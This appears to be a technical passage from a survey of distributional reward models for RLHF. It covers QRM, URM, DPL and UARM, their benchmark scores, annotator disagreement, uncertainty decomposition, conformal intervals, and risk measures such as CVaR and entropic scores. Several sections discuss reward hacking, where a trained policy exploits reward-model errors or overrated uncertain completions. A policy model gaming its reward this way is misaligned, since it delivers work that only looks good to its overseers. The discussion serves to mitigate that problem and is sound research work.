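| Version | Skywork backbone | FsfairX backbone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone alone | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Normal distribution, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Normal distribution, squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |

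The version that keeps a realistic spread scored lower than the one with no distribution, on both backbones. The best version has almost no spread left. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make it more robust. If so, the benefit comes from adding noise during training and not from modelling how judgements vary. Lou and colleagues also averaged the weights of two separately trained models for the best version, which improved its score. They left this step out for the maximum-likelihood version because it made the results worse.

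The best model again scores 0.4 points above its Skywork backbone. Part of its training data overlapped with RewardBench's test items, which affected the gating network. Without that network, the four category scores average 92.6, only 0.1 points above the backbone. Lou and colleagues use the maximum-likelihood version whenever they need a measure of uncertainty, because the other version no longer provides a useful one.

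URM treats the attributes as independent. If five attributes have equal weights and each has a standard deviation of 1, their weighted total has a standard deviation of 0.45. QRM's averaging would give 1, because it assumes that the attributes rise and fall together. Neither method's output shows a conflict between attributes whose scores are certain. If one attribute is certain to score 1 and another with the same weight is certain to score 0, both methods give 0.5 with no uncertainty.

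### How these models rank on later benchmarks

Dorka later trained QRMs on stronger backbones, which left little room for improvement on the original RewardBench. *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*, a model description that reproduces the leaderboard, lists scores of 94.4 for the 27-billion-parameter QRM and 94.3 for its scalar backbone.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with mostly new prompts written by people. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct completion out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. The table compares three distributional models with the scalar reward models they started from. Dorka names the backbones of both the larger and the smaller QRM.

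| Distributional model | Overall | Backbone's overall score | Safety | Backbone's safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QRM, 27 billion parameters | 76.7 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| QRM, 8 billion parameters | 70.7 | 71.7 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| URM, 8 billion parameters | 73.9 | 73.1 | 91.8 | 93.3 |

Two of the three models improved overall and one got worse. On safety, one improved and two got worse, by two to seven of the 450 prompts. The improvements may not come from the distributions, because each model also learned from ratings after its backbone's training had finished.

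In June 2025 the larger QRM ranked second in Malik and colleagues' table, half a point behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it is no longer near the top. By June 2026, *reward modeling*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, listed a best score of 92.1 on RewardBench 2. A newer scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series led the original RewardBench with 97.8, and its makers report in *Skywork Reward V2 Llama 3.1 8B* that the series outperforms much larger reward models. So scalar models have since gained far more from other improvements than QRM or URM gained from predicting distributions.

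Small differences on these benchmarks may not matter much for RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similarly good policies. Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models mattered more. The benchmark is also of little use for studying disagreement, because its designers made the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

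### Whose variation do the ratings carry?

Ten of QRM's 19 attributes come from UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, two datasets that use language models as judges. To create UltraFeedback, researchers prompted GPT-4 with written scoring rules. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria, as *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) describes. For instruction following, *UltraFeedback* (2023) defines a 1 as irrelevant and a 5 as full compliance.

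When each completion has only one GPT-4 rating, the data never contain two opinions of the same answer. If similar completions got a 3 and a 5, one may have been better, or GPT-4 may have been inconsistent. A quantile model trained on those ratings can predict the likely range of GPT-4's rating, but it can't learn that students and teachers would disagree about the answer.

People disagree about ratings even when they get detailed instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers rated language model answers from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and a sample answer that would score 5. Two people rated each answer independently. They gave the same rating only 52.2% of the time, and their ratings were more than two points apart 17.1% of the time. A dataset with one rating per answer would not show this disagreement.

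Collecting several human ratings doesn't help if developers then remove the disagreement. Up to five people rated each sample in HelpSteer2, which supplied the ratings for URM and the larger QRM. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports keeping only the three annotations that agreed most, and dropping about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Suppose five people rate a completion 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The first rule keeps only the three 5s, so the ratings look unanimous and the completion's 0.1-quantile rises from 1 to 5.

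This filtering removes much of what a distributional reward model is supposed to learn, though it makes sense if the aim is to find one correct score, since some outlying ratings are careless mistakes. The 2024 experiments therefore don't show whether QRM can learn how far people's opinions of an answer differ. As future work, Dorka suggests training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same completion.

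## Does the spread measure disagreement, noise or the model's own ignorance?

A wide spread can mean that readers hold different opinions of a completion, that annotators labelled similar completions carelessly, or that the reward model was trained on too few similar completions to predict the score well. Developers need to know the cause because collecting more labels reduces only the spread that comes from too little training data, and taking a majority vote removes minority opinions along with careless mistakes.

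DPL and QRM are meant to capture variation in judgements, but later researchers often use the same kind of output as a sign that the reward model may be wrong. In their survey of uncertainty methods, Zhang and colleagues describe the variance that URM predicts as ambiguity in human data, but also list it as a penalty against reward hacking. A measure of disagreement is poorly suited to that purpose, because reward hacking exploits mistakes in the reward model, and people can agree completely about a completion that the model misjudges. Nearly everyone dislikes gibberish, so a perfect measure of disagreement would give it a narrow spread, and penalising spread would do little to stop the policy from writing it.

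### Unfamiliar completions can get a narrow spread

In the version of DPL that predicts a normal distribution, the training loss depends on the predicted standard deviation only for completions in the training data. The model still predicts a standard deviation for other completions, but nothing in the loss makes it grow as they become less like the training data.

QRM can give two equally unusual completions very different spreads. Each of its quantiles is a weighted sum of features, so the distance between two quantiles is too. Suppose the distance from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile is $0.5 + 0.2h$, where $h$ is a feature that averages 0 in the training data. Completions with $h = 2$ and $h = -2$ are equally far from that average, but the distance is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

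The spread can be wide even for inputs familiar to the model, because readers may disagree or the completions may differ in ways that the model's features don't capture, such as an undetected bug in a program. More ratings wouldn't narrow the spread in either case.

### What one trained model misses

To measure ignorance, researchers usually train several reward models and look at where their predictions differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods, gives the standard way to separate this from variation in the labels. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator picks completion A over B and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the comparison, and let $\theta$ be a model's weights. Then

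$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big].$$

The first term is epistemic and measures how much the models' predictions differ. The second is aleatoric and measures the randomness that remains within each model's prediction. The table applies the formula to two groups of ten models. In each group, the average prediction is that A wins half the time.

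| Predicted chance that A wins | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten models predict 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five predict 90% and five predict 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

A single trained model has one set of weights, so its epistemic part is zero by construction, even if it outputs a distribution. *RewardUQ* classes heads that predict a mean and a variance, including DPL's, as aleatoric and leaves them out of its tests. (A head is the small final part of a network that turns features into scores.)

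One of the four methods that *RewardUQ* does test is almost the mirror image of DPL. It is a Bayesian linear head, which computes its uncertainty about a completion with features $z$ as

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two completions' features in training comparison $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Take a single feature with $z = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Before any training, $u$ is 10. After 100 comparisons whose completions differ by 1 in that feature, it is 0.1. The annotators' choices don't appear in the formula, so a hundred comparisons that split 50–50 reduce $u$ exactly as much as a hundred unanimous ones. DPL's spread can miss unfamiliarity, and this one misses disagreement.

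*RewardUQ* compared methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that none was best everywhere. The size of the language model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered most. For two model sizes examined closely, the predicted win probabilities missed the observed rates by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. However, the error of the bounds is a lenient measure because it counts only cases where the observed rate falls outside them, so a method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly.

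In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how much ten reward models with the same training data and settings differ on RewardBench. They report the average variance across the ten models, with scores running from 1 to 20.

| Category | Variance of the better completion's score | Variance of the gap between the two completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
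| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a lot for models trained identically. Most of this variation cancels when one completion's score is subtracted from another's. If the two scores varied independently and by the same amount, the variance of the gap would be about 9.4 for reasoning, about a hundred times the measured value. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant that each model adds to all its scores, and these constants inflate the middle column. *RewardUQ* addresses this in its ensembles with a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero. It is worth checking that constants don't account for most of the variance across models before using it as a warning.

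Banerjee and colleagues call the ten models independently trained, but all ten are linear heads on one frozen copy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and differ only in 2,048 weights each. If the shared features don't capture a subtle threat in a completion, none of the heads can detect it, and all ten can agree on a score that is far too high. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, although their disagreements still provide information that a single head would not.

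### Treating a wide interval as unreliable

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026) uses a single quantile model to detect unreliable scores. Its method, UARM, adds conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to calculate how wide an interval must be to contain a chosen share of outcomes.

The reward model learns $K+1$ quantiles with the pinball loss, at levels $0, 1/K, 2/K, \ldots, 1$. The median is the score. The quantiles divide the range of ratings into $K$ intervals, each of which should contain $1/K$ of the ratings, and the method can find the shortest block of $m$ neighbouring intervals for any $m$. Suppose $K = 4$ and a completion's quantiles are 1, 3, 4, 4.6 and 5. The shortest single interval runs from 4.6 to 5, the shortest block of two from 4 to 5, and the shortest block of three from 3 to 5.

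Calibration on a held-out 20% of the training data then sets $m$. For each held-out completion, the method records the smallest $m$ whose block contains the actual rating. In the example, a rating of 3.5 needs $m = 3$. To cover 90% of ratings with 99 held-out completions, the method sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Every new completion gets its own shortest block of that many intervals, which is wider where the predicted quantiles are farther apart.

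Theorem 3.1 guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of ratings fall inside the intervals if the held-out and new completions are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The intervals can still perform much worse on some completions than on others. If 80% of completions are uncontroversial and the intervals cover all their ratings, the intervals could cover as few as 50% of the ratings for the contentious 20% and still meet the guarantee.

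Theorem 3.2 guarantees close to 90% coverage for almost every individual completion as the held-out set grows. It requires independent draws from one distribution, predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones, and a rating distribution with a single peak. The quantile condition assumes much of what a developer would want to establish, since correct quantiles would give correct intervals without calibration.

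The single peak matters because the proofs require each block to contain the shorter blocks. This includes the proof of Theorem 3.1, although the theorem lists only exchangeability as an assumption. Suppose two camps of raters produce quantiles of 1, 1.1, 4.4, 4.7 and 5. The shortest single interval runs from 1 to 1.1, but the shortest block of two runs from 4.4 to 5. If calibration sets $m = 2$, a rating of 1.05 counts as covered because it falls in the $m = 1$ block, yet it lies outside the reported interval. That interval is narrow and leaves out the camp that gave low ratings. Joining all the blocks up to the chosen size would restore the guarantee but widen the intervals.

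Policy training also breaks the exchangeability assumption, because the policy's completions gradually stop resembling the held-out data. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals may become less reliable under a severe shift, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### How UARM changes the training signal

UARM works with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several completions for each prompt and compares their scores. A completion with score $r_i$ gets an advantage of $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a wordy answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the wordy answer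 gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

To reduce the influence of suspicious scores, UARM converts each interval's width $w_i$ into a noise variance $v_i = (w_i/1.645)^2$ for 90% coverage. It subtracts the average noise variance $\bar v$ from the variance of the group's scores, which leaves an estimate of the real differences between completions:

$$s^2 = \max(0,\; \sigma^2 - \bar v) + \zeta,$$

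where $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Suppose the wordy answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers have 4 each. The average noise variance is 28 and the scores' variance is about 44, so $s^2$ is about 16. The wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.38. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.20, because $\mu$ still includes the inflated score. The weight is always positive, so UARM can't correct an advantage's sign.

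The noise estimate calculated from the interval width also looks too large. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing the width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance.

A more basic problem is that the pinball loss trains the model to predict how ratings vary, while UARM treats that variation as measurement error. Suppose the interval is wide because a fifth of readers consider a completion dangerous. UARM then shrinks the completion's advantage towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. If the completion scored below the group's average, training may push the policy away from it less strongly than from a completion with the same score and a narrow interval.

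The researchers tested the reward model on three datasets. They kept the half of the test completions with the lowest predicted uncertainty and calculated R²@50, the share of the variation in the ratings of those completions that the predicted scores explained. This is a different quantity from DPL's $r^2$.

| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model | Best competing method | UARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
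| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

On data similar to the training data, completions with narrow intervals tend to have accurate scores. Some of the 0.016 to 0.030 lead over the best competitor may come from better predictions rather than better intervals, because each method also produces its own scores. The other two metrics are average errors on the same half of the data, so none of the three measures how often the intervals contain the rating.

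In the abstract, the researchers write that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. But they report only offline tests of the reward model, and in the limitations section they leave broader tests of policy training to future work, so it is still unclear whether the reweighting helps a policy.

### DPL on a deliberately mixed dataset

The relevant test for DPL is whether the spread grows when annotators use different criteria. Anthropic's HH dataset has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, but when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined them, they found that a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while people had written most of those in the harmlessness part to provoke harmful behaviour.

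To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time under the original criterion. The researchers trained both versions of DPL on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the two combined, and calculated $r^2$, the share of variance that DPL does not attribute to hidden context.

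| Training labels | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the combined data the lowest $r^2$, even though they had no information about which criterion each label used. In the normal version, the share of variance attributed to hidden context was 47% for the combined data, compared with 11% and 23% for the two single-criterion datasets. This is reasonable evidence that DPL responds to a strong hidden variable, although the single-criterion models made an extra pass over their data, which could explain part of the gap.

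The $r^2$ values are hard to interpret on their own. The normal version gave 0.53 for the mixed labels, but the categorical version gave the same value for the unmixed harmlessness labels. A developer who calculated 0.53 for a new dataset couldn't tell from that number alone whether the dataset mixed two criteria.

$r^2$ also doesn't separate disagreement from noise, because hidden context includes human error by definition. The labels here probably contained many errors. If the human and GPT-3.5 labels were equally accurate and their errors were independent, with a single correct answer to each comparison, 63% agreement would mean that each was right only about 75% of the time. Some of the 11% and 23% in the unmixed data could be due to such errors.

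The staged mixture is also more extreme than the original dataset, where a reward model can largely infer the criterion. Conflicts in ordinary data may be weaker or affect only a few topics, and the experiment doesn't show whether DPL would detect them. The experiment tests the average spread across a dataset rather than the spread of particular completions. The relabelled half would allow a more direct test, because each pair has a label under both criteria. If DPL works as intended, its spread should be wider where the two labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

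### Checking the spread against people who disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked this more directly in *Diverging Preferences*, using individual human labels. They released the separate annotations behind two datasets previously published with combined labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000, including the high-disagreement samples that its creators had filtered out. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

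Most of these disagreements weren't annotator mistakes. The researchers read samples of them and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the completions, which some annotators may have missed or judged more leniently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

Scalar reward scores barely reflected disagreement among annotators on HelpSteer2. A model trained on combined ratings scored the two completions 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Distributional reward models trained on every annotator's label were better at identifying pairs with diverging preferences, with an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a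 higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement, and guessing gives 0.5. So a distributional model can learn where people disagree if its training data preserve the disagreement. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the pairs, so the predicted spread could still be far too wide or too narrow.

Wang and colleagues used the same HelpSteer2 annotations to test their diffusion reward model. Its predicted distributions more often had several peaks when the human ratings were more divided. The human ratings often formed clusters instead of scattering around a mean, which counts against both the version of DPL that assumes a normal distribution and UARM's assumption of a single peak.

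Outside reward modelling, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested models built to predict how much people's ratings of a text vary. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was only about 0.3 to 0.45. The models underestimated the variance of contentious items and rarely predicted zero variance for items with near-perfect agreement. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often ranked items better than models that predicted the variance directly, which is some evidence for using distributional outputs.

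A perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 either, because a few raters give only a rough measure of disagreement. In the opening example, a fifth of readers rate the completion 1 and the rest rate it 5. Three randomly chosen raters would all give it the same rating 52% of the time. A model that correctly predicted a wide spread would look wrong in more than half of these tests, so a fair evaluation needs many more raters per completion than these datasets have.

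Language models used as judges do worse at reflecting human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's probabilities over possible scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 HelpSteer2 completions. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. This is another problem for QRM, because language models supplied the ratings for more than half of its attributes.

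## How is the distribution turned into one number for training?

The RLHF objective takes a single score $r(x,y)$ for each completion, so developers have to pick a formula that reduces even a perfectly predicted distribution of judgements to one number. The formula determines how much a few bad judgements count against many good ones.

Let $R$ be a random score from one completion's predicted distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $F(z)$ be the probability that $R$ is at most $z$. These are the main candidates:

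| Score | Definition | Value for a normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[R]$ | $\mu$ |
| Lower quantile | $q_\alpha = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}$ | $\mu + z_\alpha \sigma$ |
| Average below the quantile | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_t \, dt$ | $\mu - \sigma\,\phi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ |
| Mean minus variance | $\mu - c\,\sigma^2$ | $\mu - c\,\sigma^2$ |
| QRM's utility | $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda R}]$ | $-e^{-\lambda\mu + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ |
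| Entropic risk measure | $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]$ | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$ |

Here $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a standard normal distribution (about −2.33 for $\alpha = 0.01$) and $\phi$ is its density. A smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $c$ or $\lambda$ means more caution.

The quantile is the upper edge of the worst share $\alpha$ of the distribution, so it does not depend on how bad the scores below that edge are. The average of those scores, called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance, includes that information.

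### One pair of completions, six scores

Suppose completion A's scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and completion B's with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A scores higher on average, but its scores vary more.

| Score | A | B | A scores higher if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | always |
| 0.01-quantile | −1.33 | −0.66 | the level is above 0.16 |
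| CVaR at 0.01 | −1.67 | −0.83 | the level is above 0.38 |
| Mean minus variance, $c = 1$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | $c$ is below 2/3 |
| QRM's utility, $\lambda = 2$ | −1.00 | −0.61 | $\lambda$ is below 4/3 |
| Entropic risk measure, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | $\lambda$ is below 4/3 |

All five cautious scores rank B above A at these settings, but each reverses the order if the developer reduces the caution enough. For the quantile, the order reverses at the level one standard deviation below each completion's mean, where both score 0. For the entropic measure, it reverses at $\lambda = 4/3$, where both score 1/3.

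The quantile and CVaR can give different rankings at the same level. At 0.2, A still has the higher quantile, but B has the higher CVaR because CVaR averages all the rewards in the tail below that quantile.

The right setting for the entropic measure also depends on the units of the scores. If every score is ten times larger, the quantile and CVaR flip at the same levels as before, but the entropic measure flips at $\lambda = 2/15$. This is awkward for DPL with normal distributions, whose scale is arbitrary. A developer who copies $\lambda = 1$ from another project may get much more or less caution than that project did.

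### Quantiles of outputs and returns

Some methods with similar names apply these formulas to the rewards of many generated texts rather than to the score of one fixed completion. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on the CVaR of the rewards of the texts it generates, where each text has one scalar reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of CVaR but lets the user choose $\alpha$ when running the model.

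*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets developers specify improvements at chosen quantiles of the policy's output distribution. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses "quantile" to mean a completion's rank, the share of the reference model's completions that score no higher. *DisPPO*, a 2026 method, predicts a range of possible results from a partly written answer.

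None of these methods would detect the raters' disagreement over the completion in the opening example. If a policy produced that completion every time, a scalar reward model would score every output 4.2, so the 0.01-quantile of the scores would also be 4.2, even though a fifth of the raters gave the completion a 1.

### When the distribution has two peaks

That completion, with two ratings of 1 and eight of 5, also shows how the formulas for a normal distribution can give inaccurate results. Its mean is 4.2 and its variance is 2.56. The table compares the exact entropic risk measure with the normal formula, $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$.

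| $\lambda$ | Exact value | Normal formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.36 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the normal formula scores the completion too high, because it doesn't account for the bad ratings being much further from the mean than the good ones. At $\lambda = 3$ it scores the completion far too low, at 0.36, which is below the lowest rating anyone gave. It would therefore rank this completion below one that all ten people rated 1, even though none of them rated this completion below 1.

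Subtracting variance can lower a completion's score when someone's rating of it goes up, because variance also penalizes unusually good ratings. This can't happen with the exact entropic measure, a quantile or CVaR.

Here the quantile is 1 at any level up to 0.2 and 5 at any higher level, so a tiny change in the level, or in the predicted share of unhappy raters, can move the score from one end of the scale to the other. CVaR rises gradually, from 1 at level 0.2 to 1.8 at 0.25 and 3.4 at 0.5.

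Calculating CVaR for ratings takes some care. Chaudhary and colleagues define it as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. With continuous scores this is the same as the integral in the table, but at level 0.25 the quantile of these ratings is 5, and the average of everything at or below 5 is 4.2. A formula that Liu and colleagues use for training avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

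With $\eta = 5$, the average shortfall is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and 5 − 0.8/0.25 gives the correct 1.8.

### An adversary who pays to distort the distribution

So far there is no obvious way to choose $\lambda$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) derives the entropic measure from the RLHF objective and proposes a value for $\lambda$.

They imagine an adversary who may replace the predicted distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but has to pay for the distortion. The price is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The completion's score is the lowest total of average reward and price that the adversary can reach:

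$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best choice, which multiplies the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low scores therefore gain probability and high scores lose it. Substituting this choice into the total cancels the average reward and leaves

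$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-R/\beta}\big],$$

which is the entropic risk measure with $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

With $\beta = 1$ and the ten ratings, the adversary raises the probability of a rating of 1 from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average rating from 4.2 to 1.27. The penalty for this distortion adds 1.27, so the score is 2.54, as in the table above.

If $p$ is normal, the adversary lowers its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its width. The penalty for this shift is half its size, which leaves $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

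Three existing rules for combining the scores of several reward models follow from this formula. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty on distortion increases and the score approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the score approaches the lowest prediction in the group. For values in between, if the predictions are normally distributed, the score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami and colleagues propose using the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal, but tie them for simplicity. The derivation therefore explains the shape of the penalty better than its size. With $\beta = 0.1$, the normal formula subtracts five times the variance, which gives the divisive completion a score of −8.6 on a scale whose minimum is 1. The exact formula gives 1.16.

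They still recommend the normal formula when a few reward models supply the distribution. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, and finer details of the shape are even harder to estimate. Averaging $e^{-r/\beta}$ over so few models also tends to make the score too high. Developers who use QRM can apply the exact formula to its output instead.

Hahami and colleagues also write that the variance helps only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, whereas DPL and QRM predict disagreement among annotators. If the formula uses the distributions from DPL or QRM, the adversary in effect gives more weight to annotators who dislike the completion. That can be a sensible way to protect unhappy users, but the derivation is meant to counter reward hacking.

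### Why the opposite branch rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives a second formula, with the signs reversed:

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{R/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution this is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so a wider spread raises the score.

This version, which has no adversary, starts from the known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the scores are shifted so that the highest possible one is 0, one can read $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that the completion is "optimal". When the reward is uncertain, one averages that probability over the possible rewards, following ordinary probability theory.

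Suppose $\beta = 1$. A completion that is certain to score −1 gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. One that is equally likely to score 0 or −2 has the same mean score but gets a weight of 0.57, the average of 1 and 0.14. The exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so a possible high score adds more weight than an equally likely low score removes. When the weight is converted back into a reward, the uncertain completion scores −0.57 with this formula and −1.43 with the cautious one.

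Hahami and colleagues describe this as the optimal Bayesian use of an uncertain reward model when robustness isn't a concern, but in RLHF it usually is. Training on this score would reward the policy for producing completions whose scores are uncertain, which are likely to include some that the reward model overrates.

### QRM's utility as a training reward

Dorka's utility and the entropic measure rank completions in the same order. If $V$ is a completion's entropic score, its utility is $-e^{-\lambda V}$, which increases with $V$. A developer choosing the best of several finished answers would therefore pick the same one with either measure.

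Using the utility instead of the entropic score does change training, because reinforcement learning averages the reward over many completions. Suppose $\lambda = 1$. One policy always writes completions with an entropic score of 1, while another writes completions that score 0 half the time and 2.5 the other half. The second policy has the higher average entropic score (1.25 against 1), but the first has the higher average utility (−0.37 against −0.54). This is because QRM's utility penalises variation between completions as well as disagreement about each one, while the average entropic score penalises only the disagreement.

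The utility also changes how much each prompt influences training. If every answer to one prompt scores 2 points higher, the utilities of those answers and the gaps between them shrink to 14% of their former size. The KL penalty stays the same, so the effect on that prompt is about the same as making the penalty seven times stronger. The policy then learns mostly from prompts where its answers score badly. A developer may want this, but it requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Entropic scores avoid this effect, because adding 2 to every score for a prompt raises every entropic score by 2 and leaves the gaps unchanged.

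Dorka approximates the expectation by applying the utility to each predicted quantile and averaging the results. This ignores anything below the lowest quantile, at level 0.05. If 4% of ratings are 0 and the rest are 1, all 19 quantiles are 1. With $\lambda = 5$, the true entropic score is 0.61, but the score calculated from the quantiles is 1, the same as for a completion that everyone rates 1.

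### Disliking risk and distrusting an estimate

A developer can subtract spread for another reason, which is that a small sample may overstate a completion's average. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, treat both reasons in one paper. If $n$ people rate each of $K$ candidate answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every answer's true average is at least

$$\hat\mu - k\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

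minus a smaller term that is the same for all candidates. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answer's ratings, and $k$ is a constant. Four times as many ratings halve this penalty. The entropic penalty, which Zou and colleagues apply to the spread of raters' satisfaction, doesn't shrink with more data, because more ratings don't make unhappy people any less unhappy.

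*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate to penalize unusual answers, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. The estimate should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. All three penalties subtract a measure of spread from the score, but they serve different purposes and need different kinds of spread.

Zou and colleagues tested the entropic score by using it to choose among several answers that a language model had already written. They held back some annotators' ratings to evaluate the choices. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the answers with the highest average had a mean human rating of 7.56, and the standard deviation of raters' scores for the same answer averaged 0.67. Choosing by entropic score gave 7.84 and 0.60. A variant that picks the least contentious answer among those with nearly the best entropic score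 gave 8.08 and 0.55.

The rise in the average is surprising, because a cautious rule normally gives up some of the average in return for fewer bad outcomes. One possible reason is that the estimated averages were noisy, in which case avoiding high-spread answers also avoids some that looked good by luck. The variant helped most on prompts where people disagreed. In the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, its choices won 51 comparisons with the baseline, lost 4 and tied the rest. In the 20% with the least, they won 11 and lost 9.

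### Reading a cautious score from an AI judge

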